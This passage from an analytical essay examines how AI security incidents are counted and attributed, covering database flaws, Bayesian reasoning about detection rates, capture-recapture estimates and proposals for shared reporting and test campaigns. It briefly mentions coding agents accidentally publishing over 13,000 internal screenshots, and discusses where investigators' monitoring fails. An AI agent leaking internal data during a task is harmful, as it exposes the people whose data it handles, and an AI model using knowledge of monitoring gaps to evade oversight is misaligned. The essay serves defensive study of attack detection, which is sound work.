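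Automated databases have further problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find and classify news stories. Its entry *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025) records a Palo Alto Networks report as an incident, although, according to the software's note, one of the news stories describes no specific event. CrowdStrike's annual report covers many attacks but appears as a single entry, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025). The monitor's total can therefore be too high or too low.

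Summaries written by AI can also introduce errors. The OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026), an entry from April, lists Anthropic's restricted Mythos model among those that attackers had used. Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says the company found no malicious hacking activity on Mythos. Anthropic could have missed something, but its statement is the better evidence because the company runs the model, while the OECD summary is an AI system's account of news stories.

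Databases also differ in what they count. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* includes a flaw in widely used connector software and an accident in which coding agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots. Both matter for security, but neither had to involve an attacker to be listed. Adding them to Miessler's incidents would give a total with no clear meaning.

### What "we have not observed it" is worth

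If a company looks for a coordinated attack and finds nothing, that is some evidence that there was no attack. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the company was to find a real one.

If there is a 50% chance that a coordinated campaign exists, and investigators would detect such a campaign 40% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance only to 37.5%. In 200 such situations, 100 would involve a campaign, and investigators would detect 40 of those and miss 60. They would find nothing in 160 situations, made up of the 60 missed campaigns and the 100 situations without one. A campaign would therefore exist in 60 of the 160 situations where they found nothing, or 37.5%.

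If investigators would detect a campaign 90% of the time, they would miss only ten. They would then see nothing in 110 situations, ten of them with a campaign, and the chance would be about 9%. In general, if *p* is the starting chance and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after seeing nothing is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The formula assumes that investigators never report a campaign that doesn't exist. The starting chance matters as well:

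| Starting chance | After seeing nothing, if the detection rate is 40% | After seeing nothing, if the detection rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 9% |
| 80% | 71% | 29% |

Two people who read the same statement can therefore reasonably disagree about whether states are attacking AI companies. A weak search that finds nothing will make a doubter slightly more doubtful, but it won't change the mind of someone who started out fairly sure.

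If a second company also finds nothing, that adds evidence only if it could have detected campaigns the first company would miss. Suppose each company has a 40% chance of detecting a campaign, and their chances are independent. Both would miss 36% of campaigns, so a 50% starting probability that a campaign exists would fall to about 26% after both found nothing. If the companies watch the same accounts and depend on the same tips, they will tend to miss the same campaigns, and the second search adds little.

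Finding no campaigns is also stronger evidence against many campaigns than against one. At a 40% detection rate, a company has a 60% chance of missing a single campaign, but only about an 8% chance (0.6^5) of missing all of five independent ones. A company that finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that such attacks aren't common on its systems.

The public learns of a coordinated campaign only if it touches a system that investigators can see, the investigators notice it, they recognise that separate actors are working together, and they publish. No company has published a real detection rate for such campaigns, so the numbers here are invented. If the chances of the four steps are 80%, 80%, 70% and 90%, the chance of all four is only about 40%, even though each step is likely. To reach 90% overall, each step would need a chance of about 97%.

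The rate must vary widely between kinds of attack. A distillation campaign sends huge numbers of requests through the provider's computers, so the provider has a good chance of noticing it. A bribed employee who copies a model's weights might leave much less evidence. Two gangs that plan an attack in private messages and use Claude separately would look to Anthropic like two unrelated customers. The attackers' skill matters too, because those most able to attack an AI company are probably also the best at hiding.

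Google said in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks by APT groups. This statement is therefore much weaker evidence about the theft of another company's weights than about attacks on Gemini. But it is better evidence than no statement, because a company that publishes nothing may have found an attack and not disclosed it.

### Data that would help

Shared reporting would let investigators compare what each of them sees. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems to MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATT&CK database. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report more, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the reports. MITRE could reduce this problem by publishing totals and giving each incident one ID number, so that readers don't count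 the same attack twice.

*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) goes further and proposes an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. The paper also identifies obstacles: companies want to protect secrets about their data and models, someone has to take responsibility for each flaw, and researchers don't yet know which details others would need to learn from an incident. Such a third party could have helped in the RubyGems case by comparing OpenAI's records with the library's.

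Shared reports could also help estimate how many attacks nobody has reported. TIME reports that Mylius, a researcher who works on sorting AI incidents, is helping to develop a framework that borrows methods from disease surveillance. One method from that field compares two lists of cases. Suppose one company finds 40 campaigns, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second company found 12 of the first company's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all campaigns, there are about 100 in total, and the two companies together have missed about 42.

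This works only if the searches are independent and both companies could have seen any of the campaigns. Tips make the searches less independent, because they put the same campaign on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Companies would therefore need to record how they found each case. The 57 incidents with several publishers in Miessler's ledger don't show independent searches, since publishers can read each other's reports before they start looking.

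A count of bad cases also means little without the number of cases examined. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A second index by Miessler covers 154 public frameworks for running hacking agents. Attackers have used 14 of them in real attacks, so a new framework is not by itself evidence of a new threat.

For the biology section of its report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. This gives a much better sense of proportion than five alarming cases alone. AI companies could regularly publish how many accounts they reviewed, how they chose them and how many they banned for each kind of misuse. A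 random sample would be especially useful because it would include people who don't trigger the usual warning signs.

More data won't help much if the reporting stays uneven. A tracker at MIT sorts incident reports with a language model, and its classifications match those of human experts about as well as two experts' classifications match each other. But better sorting can't recover incidents that nobody submitted. The researchers warn that the reports are voluntary and therefore biased, and that the trends are only indicative.

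Outside access to the evidence would make attributions easier to check. A company can't publish everything, because prompts may contain victims' data and details that other offenders could copy. But it could let a few independent investigators read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether they agree with the attribution. All Eyes on Wagner did something similar when it independently confirmed who was behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic. These reviews would help little when the evidence no longer exists, for example because the requests went through a service that keeps no text.

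Outsiders could also measure the detection rate directly. A company could let a trusted team run harmless imitation campaigns on its service without telling the investigators when or how. If the investigators found eight out of 20, the best estimate would be 40%, although a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 65% could easily produce that result. The campaigns would have to include several teams that coordinate outside the service, or the test would measure only how well the company detects one busy user. A skilled intelligence service would probably be harder to catch than the testers, so the measured rate would probably overstate how often the company detects such attackers.
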